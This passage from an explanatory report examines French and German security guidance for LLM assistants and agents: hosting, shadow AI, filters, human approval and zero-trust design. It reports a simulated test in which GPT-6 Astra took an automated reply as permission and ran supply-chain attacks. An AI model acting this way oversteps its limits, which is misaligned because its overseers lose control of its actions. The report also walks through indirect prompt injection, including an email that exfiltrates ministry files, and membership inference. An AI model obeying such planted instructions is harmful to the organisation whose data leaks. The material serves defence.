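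The qualification also barely covers the AI itself. ANSSI published its rules in March 2022, before most organisations had used an LLM. They protect customers from intruders at the host, from other customers and from the host's own staff. An email with hidden instructions would work as well against an assistant on a qualified cloud as against one on any other cloud.

### Which services qualify, and for AI?

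ANSSI qualifies individual services, not companies. A provider with a qualified service can also sell unqualified ones, so ANSSI tells customers to choose from its official catalogue and have the contract state that the service is qualified.

Outscale, a brand of the French software company Dassault Systèmes, has had a qualified public cloud since 2019, according to its chief executive. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* also lists OVHcloud and Orange Business. ANSSI (2025) qualified Secure Temple, Cloud Temple's service for renting basic computing infrastructure. In a separate decision, ANSSI (2025) qualified the company's platform for running applications.

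The most disputed qualification went to S3NS, which offers an equivalent of Google Cloud. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes the company as a joint venture between Google and Thales, a French defence and technology group. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025), dated 17 December, qualified S3NS's infrastructure, platform and container services for three years and certified that they offer protection from non-European law. The ownership rules limit Google to 24% of the company. Bleu, a similar project by Orange and Capgemini, aims to offer Microsoft services. ActuIA reported that Bleu expected its qualification in the first half of 2026.

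It is harder to establish whether a buyer can get AI computing with the qualification. Cloud Temple advertises access to language models on qualified infrastructure, but describes its Nvidia GPUs only as part of a "sovereign" cloud. ANSSI's decision on S3NS lists broad types of service and doesn't mention GPUs or models. Qualified storage doesn't help much if the provider sends each query to an unqualified service, so before signing, a buyer should ask for the qualification decision and written confirmation that it covers the particular GPU or model service.

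### Sovereignty, cost and choice

On 17 November 2025, a day before a Franco-German digital summit, ANSSI and BSI issued a joint statement on criteria for cloud sovereignty, roughly the ability to use the cloud without depending on foreign companies or governments. ANSSI (2025) says dependence on non-European technology risks the loss of confidentiality, availability and control over infrastructure. The agencies want to develop common standards at national and European level.

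One practical reason is that a cloud company selling in several EU countries often has to get a separate certification in each, and its customers ultimately pay for this. According to heise online's *German-French Digital Summit*, the agencies want compatible criteria and compatible ways to check them. However, they committed to a joint approach only "where possible", and their predecessors had already planned a common label nine years earlier. The agencies also start from different positions. SecNumCloud limits foreign ownership, whereas BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, had recently considered how organisations could store less sensitive data in American clouds.

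BSI later published its own criteria for cloud autonomy (C3A). CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, objected that the criteria do not protect customers from American law and make dependence on large technology companies permanent, as heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports. By contrast, the German internet industry association eco (2026) argued against blanket rules based on a provider's country of origin in its response to Franco-German sovereignty criteria presented in June 2026.

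The European Commission has proposed a milder measure than an ownership limit. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, a bid could earn only 15 out of 120 points for "European added value", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. A bidder with no European technology could still win on price and quality.

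Supporters of strict rules are concerned about availability as well as secrecy. EUISS (2025), the EU's foreign policy research institute, mentions Microsoft's suspected suspension of email services for the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in May 2025. An organisation could similarly lose access to an AI assistant that runs on a foreign cloud, even if nobody read the organisation's data.

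Five French cloud companies responded to criticism that European clouds cost more and offer less when they testified under oath on 21 April 2026 before a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2026). Damien Lucas, the head of Scaleway, said that his company was on average almost 40% cheaper than the large American providers and covered 90% of customers' needs. A government review had found a need for more ready-made services, such as managed databases, but Lucas said that this had been true five years earlier and no longer was. Éric Haddad of NumSpot said that customers use very few of Amazon's services, which number about 600.

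All five companies had an interest in the answer. Lucas's price comparison covered Scaleway's services in general rather than SecNumCloud-qualified AI hosting, so it doesn't show what following R14 would cost. Haddad admitted that specialised AI processors are extremely scarce. Philippe Miltin of Outscale conceded that French companies cannot replace American ones overnight. He proposed using French clouds for sensitive data and critical work, and American ones for the rest if customers wish. His proposal is close to R14, which ties the choice of host to the project's needs and does not forbid any provider outright.

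Miltin also said that the first qualification of a hybrid service, which a French company runs on foreign technology, had shifted the debate towards technological dependence and the risk of losing the service. Lucas thought that customers should fear a sudden shutdown even more than a leak. A service such as S3NS may keep data out of Google's reach, but it still depends on Google's technology. ANSSI's rule on running without a foreign supplier addresses this, although outsiders cannot easily judge how well such a large cloud would work after a year without Google's updates. A company that uses such a service for a critical assistant could keep copies of its documents and model elsewhere so that it can switch providers.

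### Staff who use public services

In R34, ANSSI tells organisations never to put sensitive data into queries to AI services on the internet. Even an organisation with an excellent host can lose its data if an employee pastes it into a free chatbot, which ANSSI compares to uploading the file to storage that belongs to the chatbot's developer. The recommendation covers classified and restricted government information, protected research, personal data, contracts, financial records, passwords and access keys. It also applies to using an online tool to turn real records into artificial training data, because the tool has to receive the real records.

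The DGSI has published cases of this. In one, the IT director of a multinational learned that employees had used a foreign consumer AI tool to translate confidential documents. He then found that they did so regularly and without their managers' approval. This is shadow AI, though the employees meant no harm. The company told them to use an AI tool it had already bought, and set up a group to write rules. The DGSI warns that free and standard versions often use customers' data for training and may store it abroad, where foreign law applies.

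The company's response was sensible but may not satisfy R34. A paid contract can forbid training on the customer's data, and ANSSI makes a similar case for using company accounts with coding tools. But the documents still go to a server the company does not control, which is ANSSI's reason for the ban. A strict reading of R34 would also keep truly confidential documents off the paid tool, unless the tool runs on the company's own servers or on a host that meets R14.

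ANSSI gives less weight here to a provider's nationality than the DGSI does, which encourages companies to use French AI services that store their data in France. The services ANSSI names in its ban include DeepL, a translation tool from a German company. A French or German service may reduce the legal risk, but employees who use one still send the document to a third party.

A ban also covers only the organisation's own staff. DGSI's *Risques associés à l'utilisation d'applications et de solutions étrangères dans l'environnement professionnel* (2026) describes a subcontractor of a large French group in a strategic sector that used a foreign tool for all its communications on an international project, however sensitive. The tool stored and automatically summarised the exchanges, and its provider and the authorities of the provider's country could access the servers. This put the group's industrial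 processes at risk even if its own employees followed every rule. A company in this position needs to include the restrictions of R34 in its contracts with suppliers.

Approved tools can cause problems too. The DGSI also describes a company that officially used a foreign AI tool to vet potential business partners. The company consistently based its decisions on the tool's reports because it lacked the time to check them and didn't know the tool might be biased.

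The DGSI recommends that companies train staff regularly and state in their IT rules how sensitive the information in a query is allowed to be. The rules will work better if they also name an approved tool for common tasks. Without one, an employee who has to translate a 60-page contract by the evening is likely to use an unapproved tool secretly.

### Monthly reviews of access rights

Some AI products connect to an organisation's email, documents, source code and video meetings. In R35, ANSSI recommends reviewing the product's access rights as soon as the organisation activates it, because the default settings may be too open. Suppose a manager once saved a plan to close a factory in a folder that all staff could open, and nobody noticed for years because they didn't know where to look. An AI assistant can make this mistake much easier to find without bypassing any permissions, because an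 employee who asks about the factory's future may get a summary of the plan.

ANSSI wants further reviews regularly, for example every month, because an update can change what the product may access. It gives no procedure for them. One approach is to save the settings after each review and compare them at the next, then log in with an ordinary employee's account and ask the assistant for things that employee should not see. The factory plan would turn up in this test even if the settings looked correct.

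With monthly reviews, a bad update that arrives on a random day goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. That is a long time for very sensitive files, so an organisation may prefer to block each new connection until an administrator has checked it.

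## Filtering queries and answers, and limiting automatic actions

An AI assistant can misuse its access rights even when they are configured correctly, because anyone whose text the model reads may be able to influence what it does. In its 2024 guide, ANSSI recommends filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and limiting the system's automatic actions so that an attack that gets past the filters causes less damage.

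### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Most software keeps instructions and data apart. A payroll program that reads an employee's name from a database treats it as a name, whatever words it contains. One exception is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a badly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately.

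LLMs have no equivalent of that fix. A developer writes general instructions for the model in ordinary language, and the application adds the user's query and any retrieved documents. Computer Weekly's *Prompt Injection untergräbt die Kontrolle über Sprachmodelle* explains that the developer's instructions and the user's input reach the model as the same type of data, so the model can tell them apart only by their wording and what it learned in training. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends and train the model not to follow instructions between the marks, but training doesn't guarantee that it won't.

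*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), a guide written for BSI, gives the example of a model that has to summarise a website. If the site contains a sentence in the imperative, the model may follow it as an instruction instead of summarising it. This can happen by accident, or an attacker can cause it on purpose.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which ANSSI cites in the 2024 guide, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. It showed that an attacker could put instructions in material that an application would later retrieve for somebody else. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing the query. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code completion tools and applications they had built with GPT-4. In a browser with a built-in chatbot, even text invisible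 to the person reading the page affected the model.

The researchers compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's program. An injected instruction can make an assistant steal data, recommend a fraudulent website or give a false summary of a document. An email assistant that both reads and sends messages could also spread the instruction to other people, like a computer worm. The attacker may only need to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps.

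BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a security warning from July 2023, describes the problem as an intrinsic vulnerability of LLMs built into applications. Suppliers can make a model harder to manipulate, but they can't remove the weakness with a patch. The attack exploits the model's ability to follow instructions in ordinary language, which also makes it useful.

### The five filters of R25

In R25, ANSSI recommends two filters on queries, two on answers and a limit on the length of answers.

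| Function | What it examines | What it can block | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious queries | The user's query | Familiar attempts to extract training data or stored documents | New wording; an attack spread over several harmless-looking queries |
| Queries with no business purpose | The user's query | A request for help with a child's homework | A harmful request that looks like work |
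| Information about the model | The answer | Parameters and details of the training | What an attacker can infer from many ordinary answers |
| Sensitive information | The answer | Private details, project references | A translated or reworded secret; anything the organisation forgot to define as sensitive |
| Maximum length | The number of characters | A long extract from a file in one answer | A password; a long file spread over many answers |

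A filter can use fixed rules or a second AI model. A rule that looks for a project's reference number finds every exact copy of it, but misses an answer that describes the project without the number. A second model can recognise the description, but it will also make mistakes and can be vulnerable to the same injected instructions as the model it checks. If employees send 10,000 queries a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, it stops 100 legitimate queries a day, and staff will soon complain or go back to a public chatbot. ANSSI sets no target for how much a filter may miss or wrongly block, so each organisation has to choose its own.

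R25 has a more serious gap, because both query filters examine what the user types, whereas an indirect injection arrives later, in an email or document that the system adds to the query. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that some systems did not filter retrieved text. An organisation should therefore run its input filter on the full text sent to the model, although R25 does not include this step.

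ANSSI presents filters as only one layer of defence and recommends exploring ways to detect or block "some" malicious queries. Against indirect injection, it relies mainly on limiting the system's actions and connections.

### Plain text and short answers

ANSSI wants answers to contain only text, without prediction scores or other information about how the model works. A prediction score shows the probability the model assigns to a word or an answer, and some services give developers access to it.

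Scores make membership inference easier. An attacker who wants to know whether a certain complaint was in the training data can enter the first half and look at the score for the next word. If, to use invented numbers, the model gives the real next word 97% in this complaint but only 5% in similar complaints it cannot have seen, it was probably trained on this one. Without scores, the attacker has to send the same query many times and count how often each word comes back, which is slower and leaves more entries in the log but can still work.

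Removing the scores also prevents users from seeing which answers had low confidence scores. The loss is small, because a model can give a high score to a wrong answer. Showing the source passage beside the answer, as the fictional ministry planned to do, gives employees a better way to check it.

Plain text also avoids a risk that ANSSI does not mention. A program that displays formatted answers may automatically load an image from an outside server, and the request for the image can carry data out of the organisation.

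ANSSI makes the limit on answer length optional and says it depends on how the organisation uses the system. With a limit of 2,000 characters, someone who tricks an assistant into copying out a 100,000-character personnel file needs at least 50 answers. That gives security staff more time to notice, particularly if the system also limits the number of queries per user. The limit doesn't protect short pieces of information, such as a salary, and an assistant that drafts reports needs a higher limit.

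### Which actions the system may take by itself

R9 forbids AI systems from carrying out critical actions automatically. Some actions are critical to the business, such as making a bank transfer, publishing content or doing anything that could physically affect people. Others are critical to the IT infrastructure, such as changing network settings, creating a privileged account or deploying a virtual machine. A person must approve each one, for example by confirming it on a screen. ANSSI's main reason is that LLMs hallucinate and can give different answers to the same query, so R9 applies even where nobody expects an attack.

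R27 depends on where the text came from. ANSSI strongly recommends limiting or prohibiting automatic actions when an AI system has processed uncontrolled input, such as emails or data from the internet. The two recommendations combine as follows:

| | Ordinary action | Critical action |
|---|---|---|
| **Controlled input** | The system may act automatically | A person approves it (R9) |
| **Uncontrolled input** | Limited or prohibited (R27) | A person approves it, or the organisation prohibits it (R9 and R27) |

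When an employee asks, an assistant may automatically carry out an ordinary action such as adding an appointment to a calendar, but under R27 an email from a stranger should not be enough to trigger it.

ANSSI does not explain how a system can enforce R27. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, suggests making a model's abilities depend on the data it has already been exposed to. The application could withdraw the assistant's permission to send messages as soon as it opens an outside email, and restore that permission only when a new task begins without the email's text. The application would then not need to work out which sentence influenced the model. But the assistant could no longer answer outside emails automatically, which may be why the organisation bought it.

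Controlled and uncontrolled input are not always easy to distinguish. An internal report may contain paragraphs somebody copied from a website, and the file store will treat them as the organisation's own text. A strict organisation can classify all retrieved documents as uncontrolled, except those from a small set of reviewed sources.

Under R26, the organisation should document and approve every connection between the AI system and other applications. It should filter, encrypt and authenticate the network traffic, and log the connections. The receiving application should also check whether each request is allowed.

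*Whispers in the Machine* (2024) shows why an organisation should assess its system's connections together. A manipulated connection can cause the model to leak data that the system gets through its other connections. For example, a model that has just read a personnel file could include part of it in the text it sends to a translation plugin, even if the plugin has no access to personnel files.

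Encryption and authentication keep outsiders from reading the traffic or pretending to be the assistant. They do not help when an attacker has manipulated the assistant itself, because the requests really do come from the assistant. Checking what each request may do is more useful in that case. For example, a mail server could accept messages from the assistant only if they go to addresses inside the organisation.

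In R15, ANSSI recommends keeping a way to provide the service without AI, or at least a procedure that lets users bypass the system. This is mainly for failures and inconsistent answers, but it also helps during an attack. If staff still know how to search files and write emails without the assistant, managers are more likely to switch it off when they suspect an attack, rather than wait for proof while the attack continues.

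### One malicious email in the ministry

The fictional ministry's assistant can search internal files and read and send email. An attacker sends an employee a conference invitation that contains a hidden instruction to find unpublished policy files and send them to an outside address. The next morning, the employee asks the assistant to summarise the new emails.

| Stage | What could stop the attack | What happens if it doesn't |
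|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | The spam filter | The email waits in the inbox and does no damage yet |
| The employee asks for a summary | Nothing: the query filters in R25 see only a harmless request | The system adds the email to the query |
| The model receives the email | A filter on retrieved text | The model may follow the instruction |
| The assistant searches for policy files | A block on further actions after it has read outside email (R27) | It finds the files that its access rights allow |
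| It writes a message containing them | The filter for sensitive information (R25), if it runs before the email plugin | The message is ready to leave |
| The plugin tries to send the message | The mail server refuses the address (R26), or the employee refuses approval (R9 and R27) | The files leave the ministry, and nobody can get them back |
| The employee reads the summary | Comparing it with the original emails | The employee may believe a false statement or open a dangerous link |
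| Somebody notices | The log (R29) shows the cause, and staff work without the assistant (R15) | The same email may work on other employees |

The filters have to recognise harmful or sensitive text, which the attacker can reword. The block on further actions and the mail server's list of addresses work whatever the email contains, so the ministry should rely on them for its worst risks.

Access rights determine how much damage an attack can do if the other defences fail. If the search tool uses the employee's own rights, an attack on a receptionist may yield little beyond the staff handbook, while the same attack on a minister's adviser could expose the policy files. With the single account that the ministry first planned, the attack could expose the same files whichever employee received the email.

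Blocking the outgoing message does not end the attack either, because the injected instruction can also change the summary. It could make the assistant report that the deadline for commenting on a draft law has moved by a month. R9 and R27 do not cover this, since the system only displays text and the employee acts on it. To catch the error, the employee would need to see the original email next to the summary and read it.

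### What the log needs to contain

R29 lists six things to record. For the conference invitation, the log would contain:

- the employee's query, which asks for a summary of new emails
- how the system processed the query, and the text it finally sent to the model, including the hidden instruction
- the search for policy files
- the call to the email plugin
- what the output filters did
- the summary that the employee saw.

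In the cleaning contract example, investigators need both the query and the text sent to the model to tell whether the instruction came from the employee or the email. They can then search the log for the same instruction to find other employees who received it.

*Input threats*, from the software security foundation OWASP, has a longer list of what to log for AI agents. It adds whether a rule allowed or refused each action, the result, and identifiers that link related events. It also recommends storing the logs where the agent cannot modify them. An organisation that relies on human approval should also record who approved each action and what the screen showed them, neither of which R29 mentions. OWASP warns that a model's written reasoning does not necessarily show how the model reached its decision, so investigators should not treat it as a reliable explanation.

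A log this complete creates a privacy problem because it puts employees' questions, emails from people outside the ministry and extracts from personnel files in one place. ANSSI wants organisations to secure queries that contain sensitive data. It also warns that logging user data must comply with CNIL's requirements under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, especially those on how long to keep the data. The guide does not specify a period.

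Keeping logs for a short period is better for privacy but can destroy evidence. If the ministry deletes its logs after 30 days and learns of a leak after 90, it may never find the email that caused the leak. As a compromise, it could delete the full text early and keep a smaller record for longer, with the time, the user, the actions, and an identifier and hash for each document. Investigators could then retrieve the email from the mail server and check that it had not changed. This would work less well for web pages, which an attacker can edit or delete. The smaller record also shows who asked for what and when, so it still needs a deletion date and strict access rights.

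### How well current defences work

In November 2025, BSI published *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*. BSI uses "evasion" to mean attacks on a model in use, including indirect prompt injection. Paganini (2025) writes in *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* that the guidance is for developers and IT managers in companies and public bodies that run an already trained model. BSI recommends filters, isolated environments, and asking users for confirmation before the system acts.

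BSI says these measures can make attacks more difficult or reduce the damage, but that "there is no single bullet proof solution", as quoted in The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. BSI compiled the measures from public sources and checked that they already exist in tools or software libraries, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026). Developers can therefore install them, but their availability is little evidence of how many attacks they stop. BSI adds that their value depends heavily on the individual case.

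The guidance is more specific than R25 and R27 about how to build a system. Hussain, in *BSI*, a company blog post about it, gives three examples of baseline measures: keeping the model's permitted actions to a minimum, labelling data and showing the basis for decisions, and separating instructions from data in the text sent to the model. He also describes two design patterns:

- With two models, one reads untrusted text and has no access to tools. The other can use tools but does not read the untrusted text. In the ministry, the first model could summarise the invitation for the employee, but it could not search for files or send anything.
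- With a fixed plan, the system decides on its steps before it opens any email. If the plan is to read, summarise and display, an instruction in the email can distort the summary but cannot add a search for policy files.

Both patterns restrict what the assistant can do with outside text, so they suit tasks like summarising better than tasks like negotiating a meeting by email.

Models have become more resistant to prompt injection. OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026), so the failure rate was hundreds of times higher for indirect attacks. thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives results from a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan, and from a browser test by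 Anthropic. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a post by the German IT company ctsd, has less favourable figures but does not describe the tests in detail.

| Model and test | Successful indirect attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's figures | 2.87% | Cross |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan, one attempt | 0.2% | thespacelab.tv |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | thespacelab.tv |
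| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 20.0% | thespacelab.tv |
| Claude Opus 5, browser, no extra safeguards | 3.70% | thespacelab.tv |
| Claude Opus 5, browser, with extra safeguards | None in 129 scenarios | thespacelab.tv |
| Claude Opus 5, test not described | 4.8% | ctsd |
| GPT-6 Astra, test not described | 8.5% | ctsd |

Without extra safeguards, the results for Claude Opus 5 range from 0.2% to 4.8% depending on the test, so the choice of test can matter as much as the choice of model. A buyer should compare figures from different rows only if they come from the same test.

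In the browser test, one extra safeguard checked the model's input for injected instructions, and another, a separate classifier, reviewed risky actions before the system carried them out. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, which is encouraging, but the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). The test also doesn't show which safeguard blocked more attacks. Attackers adapt once they know how a defence works, so results like these may not last.

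For the ministry, the number of attempts matters most. If each email had a 2.87% chance of success and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of fifty worked would be

*1 − 0.9713⁵⁰ ≈ 77%*

On ANSSI's scale for EBIOS, that raises the score for this step from 1 for a single email to 3 for a persistent attacker. At 0.2% per email, the probability for fifty emails is about 10%, and the score stays at 1. Better models therefore reduce the risk, but the ministry would have to measure the rate for its own assistant before relying on it. Commercial products have been vulnerable too. Cross mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an indirect injection to extract data without the user doing anything.

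### Will people notice a bad action?

ANSSI and BSI both rely on human approval, which can catch an attack that every filter has missed. It is the main safeguard in R9, BSI's evasion guidance recommends it, and the zero trust paper calls for human supervision of critical decisions.

People may also approve things they shouldn't. Alt and colleagues describe automation bias, in which fluent, convincing answers lead users to trust a model too much and accept its statements without question. The DGSI's case of the company that relied on an AI tool to vet business partners is an example, but it is only one case, and the 2024 guide has no figures on how often reviewers catch bad actions.

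Approval fatigue is a related problem. Suppose 500 employees each approve 20 messages a day, and one malicious message a month reaches one of them for approval. The average employee would see a malicious message about once every 42 years, while approving more than 4,000 harmless ones each year. Because approving without reading saves time and is almost always harmless, many people will probably start doing it.

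The most effective remedy is to ask employees for approval less often. The ministry could let the assistant send messages to colleagues automatically when it has read no outside text, and require approval only for files going to outside addresses. An employee who sees one request a week has more reason to read it than one who sees 20 a day. A classifier like the one in Anthropic's browser test could check routine actions, although R9 would still require a person for critical ones.

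The approval screen should show the actual recipient and attachments, taken from the message itself. If the employee sees only a description written by the model, an injected instruction can make that description misleading. A note that the assistant had just read an email from outside would also help.

The software around the model has to enforce the approval, because the model may misjudge whether it has permission. In simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an attack and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If the tool had stayed locked until a person confirmed the action, the model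 could not have acted on that reply alone.

An organisation can test how well its staff spot suspicious requests, much as many already do with fake phishing emails. The ministry could send 50 harmless but suspicious-looking requests to the approval screen over several months. If employees approved 20, the approval rate would be 40%, which matches the score of 2 the team gave this step in its risk analysis.

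Approval at that level would reduce the chance that at least one of fifty malicious emails succeeds from 77% to about 44%, using the 2.87% success rate from OpenAI's figures and again assuming that the chances are independent. That is still too high. For its policy files, the ministry would do better to stop the assistant from sending anything to outside addresses. An employee who needs to send one of these files can still attach it by hand.

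## Zero trust design for LLM applications and agents

In their zero trust paper of August 2025, ANSSI and BSI describe a system that checks every request for access, including requests from its own components. This approach is more general than a specific rule such as a ban on sending files to outside addresses, which works when an assistant can do only one risky thing. An AI agent may search files, run programs, change a database and pass work to another agent during a single task, and nobody can write a rule in advance for every combination.

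### How a zero trust system decides

Office networks have traditionally trusted anyone already inside them. A laptop that has passed the firewall can often reach the file server, whether its owner or a thief is using it. ANSSI calls this implicit trust, because it doesn't depend on what is happening at that moment. ANSSI's introductory paper *Modèle Zero Trust* (June 2025) describes reducing implicit trust as the main aim of zero trust. Users get only the access their task requires, requests from inside the network get the same scrutiny as those from outside, and the system regularly reviews the access it has granted.

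ANSSI bases these decisions on attributes, which are facts about the subject making the request (such as a person's role), the resource (such as a file's classification) and the context (such as the time and whether the computer has the latest security updates). An enforcement point receives the request and passes it to a decision point, which compares the attributes with the organisation's rules. The enforcement point then allows or blocks access.

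ANSSI gives the example of Alice, who wants to use a file-sharing application. She logs in with multi-factor authentication during working hours, from an up-to-date office computer, and the system opens a session with the permissions of her role. She then tries several times to open files she has no right to see. The system lowers her trust level, closes her session and rejects her new requests.

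A system can check every action in a session or trust the user for a limited time after login. The second option is easier to run, but it relies on information that may be out of date. If the system refreshes its attributes every 15 minutes and an agent makes two requests a second, the agent can make up to 1,800 requests before the system detects a change.

ANSSI also sets a limit on trust scores:

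*trust in the subject ≤ trust in the sources used to calculate it*

The theoretical model allows no implicit trust, so this rule, taken literally, would keep every score at zero. Real organisations have to trust something, usually the staff directory and the decision point itself. ANSSI's *Modèle Zero Trust* (2025), a two-page summary with twelve recommendations, therefore warns about centralising access control. An attacker who controlled the decision point could grant themselves access to anything, and a failure there could lock everyone out.

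ANSSI considers zero trust a complement to perimeter defence, so it does not want organisations to remove their firewalls. It also warns that access rules are hard to write, because rules that are too loose give a false sense of security and overly strict ones stop people from working.

### Why the model cannot vouch for itself

ANSSI's definition of a subject includes automatic processes as well as people and devices, so the same rules can apply to an agent. BSI starts by assuming that an attacker has already got in, according to *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, from Germany's national coordination centre for cybersecurity (NKCS). This assumption suits LLMs particularly well.

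Checking an LLM reveals little about whether its next output will be safe. A payroll program that passes a security check at nine o'clock will probably still be safe at ten if nobody has changed the program or its server. An LLM can pass the same check, then read an email in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, and follow it. A hash of the LLM's parameters would still match because they have not changed.

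Agents make the consequences more serious. They inherit the weaknesses of LLMs but can also plan and act without human intervention, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Privacy Daily reports that ANSSI and BSI therefore warn against blindly trusting the outputs or automated actions of a system that an attacker may have compromised.

ANSSI's limit on trust scores implies that an agent's explanation for a request, such as needing a file to finish a report, deserves no more trust than the model that produced it. The decision point should therefore get the user's identity, the task and the agent's recent activity from software that the model cannot change.

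### What the six principles add

ANSSI and BSI propose six principles for the application around the model, to reduce the risks of evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. The table compares these principles with the earlier guidance, and its last column gives one reason why agents need further measures.

| Principle | Closest earlier advice | What changes with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Control of privileged accounts and connections (R10, R26) | One program acts for many people |
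| Input and output restrictions | Filters and limits on automatic actions (R25, R27) | One model's output may be another's input |
| Sandboxing | Separate environments and an isolated zone (R12, R28) | The agent may write and run code during a task |
| Monitoring, reporting and controlling | Logging (R29) | Damage may occur before a person reads the log |
| Threat intelligence | The Paris paper's advice to anticipate new threats | The same attack may work on many copies of an agent |
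| Awareness | The Paris paper's advice to train staff | Employees delegate whole tasks as well as asking questions |

The principles don't prescribe particular technologies, so each organisation has to work out how to apply them. The ministry cases below are illustrations.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) support this choice of principles. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, they argue that agents should follow principles that have guided secure system design for five decades, including least privilege and complete mediation (checking every access to every resource). Their proposed design, AgentSandbox, is a conceptual framework, so it explains how the principles could fit together but is weak evidence that they stop attacks.

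### An identity for each agent

If an agent logs in as the employee it works for, investigators can't tell from the log whether the employee opened a file, asked the agent to open it, or knew nothing about it. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece on American government systems, therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity and recording whom it is acting for. According to the article, NIST has also said that safeguards in the model are not enough and that agents need a stronger system of identity.

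In its June 2025 summary, ANSSI already asks for managed identities for automatic processes, including control over when accounts are created and closed. Agents greatly increase the number of identities to manage. If 500 employees at a ministry each start ten tasks a day and every task gets a new agent identity, the ministry has to create and remove 5,000 identities a day. It can only do so automatically, and an account that the software fails to close could keep its access for years.

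An agent cannot confirm a login code on a phone as a person would, so it would normally use a cryptographic key instead. The software around the model should hold this key and use it on the agent's behalf. If the key were in the text that the model reads, a malicious document could make the model reveal it.

### One request for a restricted file

Léa, a junior employee at the fictional ministry, asks an agent to summarise twelve reports on rail fares. One report mentions an unpublished draft decree that only the minister's advisers and the legal department may open. The agent requests the decree, perhaps because it would improve the summary, or perhaps because somebody hid an instruction in the report. The system should refuse the request in either case, because Léa isn't allowed to open the decree.

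Following ANSSI's sequence, the check could work like this:

1. The agent's request goes to the enforcement point in front of the file store. The agent has no other route to the files.
2. The surrounding software proves the agent's identity. It also presents a token created when Léa started the task, which names her, the twelve reports and an expiry time.
3. The decision point looks up the attributes. Léa has no right to open draft decrees, the file is restricted, and the task covers only the reports. The request comes during working hours from an up-to-date server.
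4. The decision point refuses, because neither Léa's rights nor the task include the file.
5. The enforcement point blocks the request and records the reason. The agent can still summarise the twelve reports.

The request was not acceptable, even though the time of day and the state of the server were fine. These attributes help detect a stolen laptop, but they are of little use for judging an agent that runs all day on a well-maintained server, so Léa's rights and the scope of the task matter more.

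The rule for the decision can be written as

*files the agent may open = files Léa may open ∩ files the task needs*

where the symbol ∩ means the files that belong to both groups. With some invented numbers, the options compare as follows:

| Account the agent uses | Files within reach | The restricted decree | A colleague's report that Léa may open but the task doesn't need | What the log identifies |
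|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared service account | 2,000,000 | Opened | Opened | The service |
| Léa's own account | 40,000 | Refused | Opened | Léa |
| An agent identity limited to Léa's rights and the task | 12 | Refused | Refused | The agent, Léa and the task |

Running the agent with Léa's rights prevents the decree from leaking and accounts for most of the reduction in risk. Limiting the agent's access to what the task requires also protects the other 39,988 files that Léa can open. FedScoop similarly argues that an agent that summarises documents may need to read one set of data but has no reason to change records or search other systems.

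Shared accounts remain tempting because they are easier to set up: a developer connects the agent to the file store once and doesn't have to pass on each user's rights. The ministry planned to use one for its first assistant. An organisation that already has a shared account can add a filter that checks the user's rights after the search, but a mistake in that filter can expose every file.

Somebody also has to decide which files the task needs. If the model lists them after reading the reports, a hidden instruction can add the decree. Léa should therefore choose the reports, or a folder, before the agent reads anything. This is easy for a summary of twelve known documents but much harder if she asks for everything the ministry has on rail fares, since she is looking for documents she doesn't know about. The ministry could let the agent search all the less sensitive files that Léa may open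 and require a separate decision for anything else.

Sometimes Léa will have a good reason to see the decree. Her approval is not enough, because she cannot grant a right she doesn't have. The agent's request should go to the legal department, which could allow access for that task until the evening. If such requests take three days, employees will look for ways around the system. Zhang and colleagues include psychological acceptability among their principles because people have to be willing to use a security measure as intended.

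### Restrictions on text and memory

The 2024 guide already covers filters on queries and answers. An agent needs the same filters at each step, because the result of a search or a program becomes the model's next input.

A strict output format can help where a task allows it. If an agent only has to find the date of a meeting in an email, the software can accept a date from the model and reject everything else. An attacker could still make the model return the wrong date, but could not add a request to forward the email. The method doesn't work for a summary, which has to be free text.

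Memory can let a malicious instruction persist beyond a single query. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, agents often combine a language model with tools, outside data, planning and memory. The memory may be a file of notes that the agent keeps from one task to the next. If on Monday the agent reads an email containing a malicious instruction and saves that part of the text, the instruction can return on Thursday in an unrelated task.

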